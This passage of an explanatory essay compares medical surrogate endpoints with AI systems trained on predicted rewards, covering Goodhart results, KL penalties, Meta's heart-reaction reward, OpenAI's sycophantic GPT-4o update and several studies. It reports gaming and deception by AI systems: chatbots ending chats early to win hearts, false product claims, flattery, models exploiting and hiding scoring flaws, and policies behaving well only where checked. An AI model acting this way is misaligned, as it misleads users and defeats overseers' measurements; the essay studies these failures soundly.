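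His replacement condition, Actual Balance, requires that some neglected feature start above its minimum and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum be worse than the starting state. Maximizing the proxy must then end in a worse state than the one it started from. This condition is easier to accept, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the main difficulty is judging whether a real case meets it. The result also doesn't show how soon the harm begins, only where the process ends. Neth suggests stopping when the true value starts to fall, but he concedes that the effects may be delayed, as with the subscription company, which would learn of the fall a year late.

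Other proofs depend on heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers shrinks extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, that correlation becomes negative, and stricter selection does harm.

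For a measure whose correlation with the goal is 0.99, their rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is to select no more strictly than the top 14%. With normally distributed errors, their formula allows selecting about one in 50 billion. Safely picking the top 1% with thick-tailed errors would require a correlation of 0.99995. A correlation measured on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to how strictly one can select, unless one also knows how often large errors occur.

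### Limits on how far the policy may move

RLHF developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reward, which keeps the trained policy close to the original, where the reward model is more reliable. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had the same kind of effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

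Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while being no more useful. Suppose the original model gives some absurd answer once in a billion conversations, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at a million points. A policy that gives this answer once in 10,000 conversations and otherwise behaves as before gains about 100 points per conversation on average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.001.

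If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, the penalty works, and usefulness keeps rising as developers relax it. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for text that one of the models scored too highly. The best they found scored only about 2 points above ordinary answers and was so improbable that using it would have raised the divergence penalty far more than the reward. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of usefulness and note that future reward models may behave differently.

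A bounded reward also prevents this failure, and the subscription company's predictor is bounded because a probability can't exceed 1. But the agent can still talk customers into agreement, which can raise the forecast from 0.6 to 0.9 without any extreme score.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a different penalty. They measure how often the old and new policies reach each situation and take each action there, then compare these frequencies using the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared ratio of new to old frequencies. For the absurd answer above, the chi-squared divergence is about 10, which is 10,000 times the KL figure. With this penalty they can prove a minimum improvement in the true reward, and the penalty can be weaker when the proxy is better correlated with the true reward. It worked better than the usual penalty in their simulations, although developers still have to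 choose its strength.

### Measured reward up, true reward down

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was based on citations, legal jargon and length, not on whether the answer was correct. During training, the reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

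After training, the model gave a properly formatted answer to only 10.9% of the questions, down from 90%. It was right on 66% of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, compared with 56% before, but that is too few answers to tell much about its ability. Long responses may have been cut off before reaching the answer, because the reward favored length, the answer had to come last, and the experiment limited responses to 256 tokens (word fragments). The damage also looks smaller if wrong answers count against the model, since right answers minus wrong ones fell from about 10% of the questions to 3%.

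*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran experiments to improve a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of groups. The agent raised the coherence score by creating ever finer groups, until the groups at the deepest levels held single items and the hierarchy was unusable. The developers capped the number of levels and added another measure of usability. In 15 runs, the agent never met all three usability targets at once. The developers concluded that the targets conflicted, which the single score had hidden.

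One way to limit such failures is to correct the reward before training on it. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) asked which outputs experts should check if they can check only a few. Checking the untrained model's typical outputs misses rare mistakes that the reward model overrates, and training then makes those mistakes common. Their method, envelope sampling, finds the highest probability that training could give each output across all plausible corrections of the reward. Experts then check outputs in proportion to these probabilities.

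They tested it on notes that a language model wrote from transcripts of doctors' appointments. A second model scored the notes for completeness and overrated those with invented vital signs. A stronger model, standing in for physicians, rated eight notes, and the researchers used its ratings to revise the scoring instructions. The figures below are for notes after the longest training run.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
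|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After training, eight ordinary notes checked | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, eight envelope notes checked | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Completeness scores rose in both trained groups. Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but quality was barely better than the untrained model's, and no physician judged the notes.

In a second test, a model answered trivia questions after a user stated a wrong belief, and the scorer rewarded agreement with the user. Training raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 checked answers, ordinary sampling left the error rate above 33%, while envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%.

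The theory assumes the flawed reward is already fairly close to the true one, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say developers typically cannot verify. The method also needs a true verdict on each checked output. A physician can give one in minutes, but the subscription company has to wait a year for one.

### How a policy differs from a molecule

Training a model tests far more candidates than drug development does. Chemists may screen thousands of molecules in the laboratory, but few reach a trial that measures the surrogate in patients. Companies have taken only a handful of CETP inhibitors that far, whereas Sahoo and Shenk's small experiment scored about 15,000 responses in a little over four hours.

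The count understates the difference, because training also accumulates changes. Picking the best of n independent candidates yields slowly diminishing returns, and the KL divergence from the original policy grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced, and Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Training can therefore reach behaviour that the original policy would almost never have produced and for which the predictor has no data.

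A drug also can't respond to how investigators measure it. Flecainide slows the heart's electrical signal whether they count extra beats or deaths. A sufficiently capable policy can model its scorer and adjust its behaviour to what the scorer detects. The legal model didn't need this ability, since trial and error was enough to make its responses longer. But a policy that predicts the scorer's mistakes could exploit errors that trial and error would rarely find. It could also behave well on the cases that developers check and badly elsewhere, so an additional check might move the misbehaviour without reducing it.

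Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to behave strategically, and warned that their formulas might break down for stronger ones. Neth cites 2025 research in which language models exploited flaws in the scoring of coding problems and obscured that they had done so. This is evidence of strategic behaviour, but it doesn't settle how detailed an understanding of the scorer the models had.

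Drug companies model their scorer. They know what the regulator accepts, and they choose the patients, the dose, the comparison treatment and often the endpoint. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) points out that when several parties optimize at once, some can deliberately exploit the ways another's measure fails. But a company's influence over a trial is limited. Pfizer wanted torcetrapib to succeed, yet the drug raised the death rate in Pfizer's own trial, where the safety board was counting deaths. A policy that models its scorer is different because it is itself the treatment being tested, and it can act strategically during the trial.

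## What has happened when AI systems were trained on predicted outcomes?

The subscription company is a made-up example, but real companies have trained AI systems on early signals they expected to predict a later result. Some then measured only the early signal. Others waited a week or a month for the result, or simulated it.

### Meta's "Love" reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta turned these reactions into a training reward.

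The researchers wanted a signal that reflected long-term satisfaction, and they chose heart reactions after comparing three signals from each user's first day. They checked which signals were linked to the user still being active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts the user had sent. A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher was linked to 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings was linked to 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down ratings to 7% lower odds.

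They then trained a predictor to estimate, from up to ten turns of a conversation, the probability that a user gives the latest reply a heart. Before using it as a reward, they tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had already compared in live tests. The predictor's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave that version. None of the ten had been directly optimized for hearts.

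Finally, they trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Three copies differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Meta randomly assigned each user to one of the three and collected at least a million prompts per copy.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's average score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
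| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,100 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Users active on days 8–14 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger. The evidence for the smaller gain is weak because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent when they calculated its significance (P = 0.034), even though Meta had randomized users and one user can give many hearts. The larger gain is much too big for this error to explain.

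The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its developers did not intend. People often use a heart to close a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot with the largest weight on hearts started ending conversations before the user had finished. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again when the user typed more. Both heart-trained chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

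Meta used the predictor as a proxy for hearts, and hearts as a proxy for users coming back. The live test checked the first proxy after optimization, and the predictor still ranked the three chatbots correctly. Han and colleagues report no such check of the second. They mention retention only as a signal to explore in future work, although randomly assigning users to the three chatbots created an ideal setting for counting who returned.

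The original correlation would have predicted almost no effect on return anyway. The larger weight raised the heart rate by 0.028 percentage points. If a 10-point increase goes with 8% higher odds of returning, a 0.028-point increase goes with about 0.02% higher odds. If half of users would have returned regardless, that is about 5 extra people in every 100,000. The true benefit might be larger if each heart reflects satisfaction among many people who never tap anything, but the correlation can't show how much larger. Any noticeable effect on return would have to come from the other changes, such as a more cheerful tone, less helpful answers and early goodbyes, and the first-day data don't show whether those help or hurt.

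### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI trained an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly on a similar signal. The update reached users by April 25 and made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began rolling the update back on April 28.

OpenAI explained the failure in two 2025 post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed the chatbot's memory and used fresher data, and OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI didn't give the reward weights in either post-mortem,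 outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in live tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, and it launched the model because of the users' response. The live tests and the new reward both depended on what users liked in the moment, so a flattering model would tend to do well on both.

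Meta proposed a check with the same weakness: blocking any new model that lowers the predicted heart score. But Han and colleagues warned against using it alone, because the score mostly captures a positive tone.

### Asking for the rating later

Users give thumbs and hearts before they find out whether the advice was any good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the rating comes after the consequences. In their method, hindsight simulation, a language model simulates the consequences of the advice, and a person or model sees them before giving a rating.

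Their main test was a simulated shop. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the full specifications of the three on sale. The customer asks questions, then buys one or leaves. The researchers gave a score of −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, and less if a cheaper one also had the feature.

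A large language model played the customers and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. In one version it compared chats as soon as they ended, and in the other it first learned whether the purchase had met the customer's requirement. When it compared chats immediately, the trained chatbot's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while customers' true result fell to −0.71. This chatbot had learned to claim 8K resolution for televisions that didn't have it. When the model learned the outcome first, the chatbot's average rating was only 0.41, but customers' true result was +0.18.

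The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with two chatbots trained in these two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning if the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. For the chatbot trained on hindsight, the quick rating people gave before then was correlated with the true result. For the chatbot trained on the quick rating, the researchers found no significant correlation, though with about 100 people per chatbot they could have missed a weak one. This comparison, which Meta's study did not make, suggests that training on the quick rating had made that rating nearly useless for predicting the outcome.

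The method depends on the simulator, but perhaps less than one would expect. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, the true result fell from 0.18 to 0.12. They argue that a simulator's mistakes do little harm if it isn't given the chat, because the chatbot then can't make its forecast more favorable.

This protection is incomplete because the chatbot still influences what the customer buys. If the simulator overrates a brand, the chatbot can earn reward by steering customers to it. The shop is also an easy case because the simulator can look up the outcome in a table of product specifications. No table records whether a customer will still be subscribed in a year, so a simulator would have to predict it and would have the same gaps in its data as other outcome predictors. The people in the study also made only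 imaginary purchases, and read on a screen whether each one had met its requirement.

### Recommendation systems that look past the next click

Companies that run recommendation systems have more practice at waiting for results, because they can randomize millions of users and count how many come back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images, added "downstream rewards" to its ranking. For each image it might show, the ranking model predicts what the user will do later in the session, such as saving or downloading other images, and adds this to its prediction of the immediate response.

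To choose which actions to reward, the researchers looked at people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the researchers looked for behaviour that preceded this change. Some signals reversed depending on the comparison. For example, people who clicked more than usual were more likely to become regular users, but those who clicked more than usual per image shown were less likely to. The raw count had mostly measured browsing, because people who browse a lot click a lot. Saving images and exploring related images in depth predicted higher activity in both comparisons.

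The resulting model was a modest predictor, ranking a person who became a regular user above one who did not about two times in three. Wang and colleagues therefore used it only to shortlist rewards, which they tested on 1.5% of the traffic for three to four weeks. Rewarding deeper sessions raised "successful sessions", those with at least one meaningful action, by 0.36% and the number of weekly users by 0.1%. Similar rewards in the site's notifications raised the number of weekly users by about 0.11%.

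One reward failed at first. It penalized images that people were likely to enlarge and then close within a second, because the researchers had noticed that people seldom did anything useful afterwards. Overall results on the home page improved. But over a longer measurement period, the less active users returned less often and did less, and people used other parts of the site less.

The researchers traced the problem to the one-second cutoff. For regular users, a glance of under a second rarely leads to further engagement, but for less active users the threshold is about half a second. The penalty had therefore counted some of the less active users' promising glances as failures. In a month-long test, using separate cutoffs increased successful sessions by 0.16%, with a positive trend in daily and weekly users for both groups.

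A team that stopped at the first overall result would have kept a harmful reward. But the longest follow-up here is about a month, and visiting Pinterest more often is only a proxy for benefiting from it.

### A forecast of the seventh day

Of these studies, *DMRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, comes closest to the subscription company's plan. The researchers trained a language model using a forecast of a delayed result as the reward, and they measured the actual result when it arrived.

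The language model edits a document of instructions for tuning the company's advertising system. A second AI agent, which doesn't change during training, reads the edited document and adjusts the advertising settings. The company tries the new settings on some users, while a control group keeps the best known settings. After one day, a predictor forecasts the seven-day result, and this forecast becomes the main part of the reward. The predictor was fitted on about 12 million records from past experiments. The company then checks time spent in the app, advertising revenue, and a combined measure that converts both into money.

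Zhang and colleagues compared their training method with three others that used the same predictor. The figures are changes relative to the control group.

| Training method | Time in app, day 1 | Time in app, 7 days | Ad revenue, day 1 | Ad revenue, 7 days | Combined value, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | −0.020% | +0.082% | +0.644% | +0.960% | +0.052% |
| SkillOpt | +0.012% | +0.069% | −0.515% | +0.548% | +0.024% |
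| SKILLRL | +0.101% | +0.133% | −1.547% | −0.430% | +0.004% |
| SAGE | +0.049% | −0.094% | +0.757% | −0.911% | −0.049% |

SAGE was the only method in its comparison to improve both measures on the first day, but it worsened both over the week. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, showed the same pattern in a separate comparison. A good predictor was therefore not enough to make the training safe. The tables don't give the forecasts for the finished systems, so it is unclear whether SAGE and GRPO found settings that the predictor overrated or failed to optimize the forecast.

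Some of these differences may be noise. The tables have no confidence intervals, and the full method's gain in combined value was 0.052%, 0.042%, 0.021% and 0.064% in four comparisons run at different times. The gap between first and second place is smaller than the spread among those four gains. Zhang and colleagues draw conclusions only within each comparison, and they consider a gain of 0.01% meaningful for the business. Their combined measure covers seven days, although they call it "Life Time Value".

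### Ninety simulated days

None of these studies trained a language-model agent on a forecast of something months away and then waited to see whether it happened. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* has the longest horizon, with agents that buy fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. Their reward is based on the business's final profit, not on a forecast.

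The simulator lets the researchers see delayed effects that a real company might miss. A restaurant that receives too little produce cuts its orders, but only over the following weeks. The leading language models connected falling orders to their own short deliveries in 21.4% of the runs where restaurants could cut orders this way. They both made this connection and protected all their customers within three days in only 3.7% of those runs.

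In an early experiment that resembles the drug failures, researchers trained an agent on a daily score for how well it restocked individual items. The daily score rose, but 90-day profit fell. The score did not account for how delivery fees, ageing stock and a shared cash budget connect one day's purchases to another's.

Training on the late result worked better, but it was slow. The agent learned from a group of four attempts from the same morning only when some beat the reference profit and others fell short, which happened in half of the 16 groups. On a business it had not seen in training, the agent lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 before training. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be luck.

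The agent's behaviour changed more clearly. It withdrew protection from its customers about once a quarter instead of about six times. But it spent $11,868 a quarter on expensive emergency purchases to keep its promises, nearly three times as much as the best frontier model. The researchers had taught it to avoid one delayed loss, but its habit of holding too little stock led to another.

### Is a predictor that reads everything safer than a blood test?

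A blood test measures a few quantities, and a drug can harm the patient through any of the others. Torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone, for example, did not appear in the HDL reading. A predictor that reads a whole conversation has much more information. If an agent is rude to a customer or makes the customer explain the problem three times, the transcript shows it, so there are fewer ways for harm to go unmeasured.

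However, the transcript doesn't show whether the agent's statements are true. It shows that the agent promised a refund but not that the refund arrived, so an agent that doesn't keep its promise can score as well as the staff who did. The false 8K claims in the simulated shop were errors of this kind, and Han and colleagues found that Meta's predictor was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies.

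Hidden information can also mislead the predictor. Suppose staff gave discounts mainly to customers whose account notes showed they were about to leave. Many of those customers left anyway, so a predictor that can't see the notes may score discounts as harmful even if each one helped.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, measured how much a transcript adds. They cite Prentice, as well as Fleming and DeMets, and describe scores of an AI agent's work process as surrogates in the clinical sense. Their agents wrote tests meant to detect a known bug in a program. Anyone can see whether such a test runs and fails on the faulty code. Using a repair hidden from both the agents and the scorers, the researchers also checked whether the test passes once the bug is fixed and still fails after an unrelated change. Of 722 tests that ran and failed on the faulty code,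 only 208 met this stricter standard.

Five language-model judges then scored the 1,255 transcripts. Yan and colleagues tested whether the scores improved a prediction that already used the visible result and the cost of the run. They measured improvement by the gain in AUC, the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure. The four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters added nothing detectable. The one with 32 billion added 0.050 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.095). Its gain fell to 0.020, with an interval that just included zero, when the prediction also used eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read and how often it had run its tests.

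This is a weaker test than Prentice's. It measures whether the score helps to predict the outcome, whereas his criterion would require two different agents with the same score to succeed equally often. A developer who uses the score to choose between agents, or to train one, needs to know whether it meets Prentice's criterion. Yan and colleagues did not train anything on their scores.

One of their results suggests what might happen if someone did. They hid all the agent's tool output and left only its own account of its work, and the largest judge's accuracy hardly changed. As they point out, the judge may have been relying on the agent's description of itself, which is the part of a transcript that training can most easily alter. Counts have the same problem, since an agent rewarded for the number of times it runs its tests can run them for no reason. Meta's predictor read ten turns of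 conversation and passed its checks, but the chatbot still raised its score partly by saying goodbye.

Richer predictors did seem to help at Kuaishou. The simplest version of its predictor led to a 0.028% loss in combined value, while the full version, which modelled groups of users separately and looked up similar past experiments, led to a 0.042% gain. That difference is larger than the variation between the company's own runs. But Kuaishou's predictor uses what users did on the first day of a randomized test, which the language model can influence only by changing what those users see. An agent writes part of its own transcript, so it can raise a score based on that transcript by changing its wording without changing anything for the customer.

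## How does medicine check a surrogate, and which checks carry over to predicted rewards?

Kuaishou checked its forecasts against what users did over the following week. Medical statisticians similarly compare surrogates with patient outcomes across dozens of finished trials, and regulators often require another check once a drug is on the market.

### Validation across trials

Few real surrogates are likely to meet Prentice's criterion. In 2000 the statisticians Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed a test that an imperfect but useful surrogate can pass. They collect randomized trials that measured both S and Y, and treat each trial as one data point. Trial i has an effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and an effect on the outcome, βᵢ. They then fit a line through the trials:

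βᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁αᵢ + error

Trial-level R² is the share of the variation in the effects on the outcome that this line explains. If it is 1, a drug's effect on the surrogate exactly predicts its effect on the outcome. If it is near 0, drugs with larger effects on the surrogate do not tend to have larger effects on the outcome.

The correlation among individual patients instead measures whether patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer whichever drug they take, so this correlation can be strong even if delaying tumour growth does not prolong survival.

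Trials in stomach cancer show the difference. In 2013 an international group published two analyses of pooled patient records. One, by Oba, Paoletti and colleagues, covered about 3,300 patients in 14 trials of chemotherapy after surgery, and its surrogate was the time until the cancer returned or the patient died. The other, by Paoletti, Oba and colleagues, covered about 4,100 patients in 20 trials in advanced disease, and its surrogate was progression-free survival.

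| | After surgery | Advanced disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation among patients | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Trial-level R² | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Surrogate threshold effect (hazard ratio) | 0.92 | 0.56 |

In advanced disease, doctors could predict a patient's survival fairly well from when the cancer grew. But the drugs' effects on growth explained only about 60% of the variation in their effects on survival, and that estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 100%.

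The surrogate threshold effect, in the last row, is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can confidently predict any benefit on the outcome. Suppose a fitted line predicts that a drug's effect on survival is half its effect on progression, with both measured as the logarithm of the hazard ratio, and that the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1. The 95% range around a prediction then extends 0.196 either way. For the whole range to show a benefit, the drug's effect on progression must be at least 0.196 / 0.5 = 0.39, which means a hazard ratio of about 0.68 or lower. A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.8 would delay progression, but one could not confidently predict from this line that it would lengthen survival.

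After stomach surgery, a drug has to cut the rate of relapse or death by at least 8% for that reduction to predict longer survival. In advanced disease, it has to cut the rate of progression or death by at least 44%. A new trial's estimate of the effect on the surrogate is uncertain, so a cautious reader would want the whole confidence interval to be beyond the threshold.

### Drugs outside the validated range

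The stomach cancer trials tested chemotherapy. Using the line fitted to them for a new drug assumes that the new trial comes from the same population of trials, which may not be true if the drug works in a new way. A line fitted to statin trials would have predicted fewer cardiovascular events on evacetrapib, a CETP inhibitor that lowered LDL, but the hazard ratio was 1.01. More statin trials would have made the line more precise but no more relevant to CETP inhibitors.

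Some statisticians directly estimate the risk of harm in the new trial. Hsiao and Parast describe a 2015 method by Elliott and colleagues that calculates how large a benefit on the surrogate must be before a harmful effect on the outcome becomes unlikely. The method assumes that effects are normally distributed across trials, so it could still fail for a drug with an unprecedented side effect.

### The surrogate index

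Economists also have to wait for outcomes. A job-training programme may affect earnings for decades, which a two-year experiment can't measure. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed the surrogate index for such cases. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) explains that the method uses two datasets. One comes from a randomized experiment and contains the treatment T, short-term results S and background characteristics X, but not the long-term outcome Y. The other is an older, observational dataset that contains S, X and Y, but not T.

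1. In the older data, fit a model μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], the average long-term outcome for people with those short-term results and characteristics.
2. Calculate μ for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average for the untreated group from the average for the treated group.

If the average predicted probability of renewal is 0.77 for customers who talked to the new agent and 0.74 for those who talked to the old one, the estimated effect is 3 more renewals per 100 customers. The subscription company's outcome predictor is therefore a surrogate index, but the company uses it to design the treatment, while economists use such an index to measure the effect of an existing treatment.

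The method depends on two assumptions. Surrogacy adds background characteristics to Prentice's criterion, so that among people with the same S and X, knowing the treatment gives no further information about Y. Comparability means that people with the same S and X have the same expected outcome in the old data as in the new experiment.

Hung and Chen describe three ways these assumptions fail. An unmeasured factor, such as ability, may affect both who received the treatment in the old data and how they fared later. An unmeasured factor may also affect both S and Y, as free time does for viewing and renewals. Or the treatment may affect Y without passing through S. Their method handles the first two by using measurements that partly reveal the unmeasured factor. In a job-training study, these could be test scores from before the programme and a survey of motivation after it. When they applied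 the method to Job Corps, a US training programme, it came close to the experimental results in cases where the ordinary index was biased. But because neither dataset contains both T and Y, the method still has to assume that the treatment affects Y only through S, so it can't protect against effects like the one that probably killed patients in the drug trials.

### What technology firms have learned

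*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The typical problem is to predict, from seven days of data, how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later.

Most participants thought it rare for a short-run gain to become a long-run loss. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The short-run version of the long-run metric was often as good a guide as any more complex index.

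The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content. Facebook removed quality terms, including those that demote clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. The group was more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. A two-month check might have missed both reversals.

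Firms can fit an index in two ways. An observational index comes from records of ordinary users, so it absorbs hidden causes such as free time. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, observational methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes the wrong sign. An experimental index comes from past randomized experiments. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) explains that randomization spreads users with more free time evenly between the groups. If experiments that raised viewing also raised renewals, free time can't be the reason.

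This is much the same design as trial-level validation. Most experiments barely change anything, so chance accounts for much of the difference between the groups. If the treated group happens to include more keen users, both viewing and renewals will look higher, and across many experiments this produces a relationship between S and Y even when no treatment had any effect. Bibaut and colleagues avoid this problem by randomly splitting the users in each experiment and measuring the change in S in one part and the change in Y in another. Both parts test the same treatment, but the chance differences in one are independent of those in the other.

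Participants in the workshop preferred experimental indices, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to fit one. An index also performs well only on experiments of the same class as those used to fit it. One participant gave a hypothetical example in which engagement on day 7 had predicted engagement on day 60 in past experiments. A team could raise day-7 engagement by sending users a notification every seven days, which would break that relationship.

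Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found signs that both surrogacy and comparability fail in 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company. Their alternative predicts a new experiment's effect on day 55 using only past experiments that had similar effects over the first few weeks. It predicted better than the competing methods in their data, but it can't help when no past experiment resembles the new one.

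### Confirmatory trials and the 2022 law

Regulators can also let a drug on the market and check the prediction afterwards, as they do under accelerated approval, but companies have often been slow to finish the confirmatory trials. In 2022 the US government's Office of Inspector General found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were behind their original completion dates, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

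In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that cleared deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain, and three members of the agency's advisory committee resigned over the decision. Congress responded in late 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way when it grants accelerated approval. The timing matters because patients are less willing to join a trial, where they may not get the drug, if a doctor can prescribe it. The act also gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval and requires companies to report on their trials every 180 days instead of every year.

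In 2025 the FDA also drafted guidance on survival in cancer trials. According to a commentary in BioSpace, the draft favours overall survival as the primary endpoint where feasible. It does not require every drug to prolong life, but when a trial uses another primary endpoint, it recommends that investigators decide in advance how to assess survival, so that they can detect harm.

None of this binds a company whose drug wins regular approval on a surrogate. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs between 2006 and 2025. Only a little over a quarter were accelerated, and in recent years most approvals based on surrogates were regular. The surrogates have also become weaker. Tumour shrinkage was the primary endpoint for 10% of approvals in 2006–2010 and 42.6% in 2021–2025, while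 the share based on overall survival fell from 40% to 18.7%.

### Bitopertin

Erythropoietic protoporphyria is a rare inherited disease in which protoporphyrin IX, a substance that reacts to light, builds up in red blood cells, so sunlight causes severe pain. Bitopertin, a pill from Disc Medicine, reduces the build-up. The company tested it on 75 adults for 17 weeks and reported the results in *Disc Reports Topline Results from Phase 2 AURORA Study of Bitopertin* (2024).

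| | Placebo | 20 mg | 60 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in protoporphyrin IX | +8.0% | −21.6% | −40.7% |
| Hours in sunlight on days without pain | 133.9 | 175.1 | 153.1 |

The differences in sunlight hours were not statistically significant. Patients on the lower dose spent more time in the sun than those on the higher dose, although their protoporphyrin had fallen only half as much. Painful reactions, however, became significantly less frequent at the higher dose.

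Disc Medicine (2025) said that the FDA agreed in 2024 to accept protoporphyrin as a surrogate for accelerated approval, but the agency refused the company's drug in February 2026. In its letter, the FDA (2026) applied two tests. The trial had to show an effect on the surrogate, which it did, and the surrogate, including the size of the change, had to be reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher*, the agency called the 40% fall in protoporphyrin "relatively modest" and said that neither of the company's trials had shown a link between lower protoporphyrin and better tolerance of the sun.

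A surrogate threshold effect would answer the question about size. But the disease is rare and has had too few trials to fit a regression line through their results, so the FDA had to use its judgment.

The forecast turned out to be right. In October 2026 the company announced results from APOLLO, its planned confirmatory trial, in 183 adults and adolescents. BioSpace's *Disc's rebuffed rare blood disease drug sets up FDA re-do* reports that bitopertin cut protoporphyrin by 41.4% compared with placebo, about the same as before, and that patients spent 12.2 more hours in the light during the sixth month. Disc Medicine (2026) expects an FDA decision by mid-2027, more than a year after the refusal. If the company's own summary figures hold up, patients will have waited that long for a drug that works. The refusal was still reasonable on the evidence available in February, because the only randomized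 comparison of sunlight hours had been inconclusive.

### Ivonescimab

Ivonescimab is an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours and restricts their blood supply. Summit Therapeutics tested it in HARMONi, a trial of patients with a form of lung cancer already treated with targeted drugs. All the patients received chemotherapy, and half also received ivonescimab.

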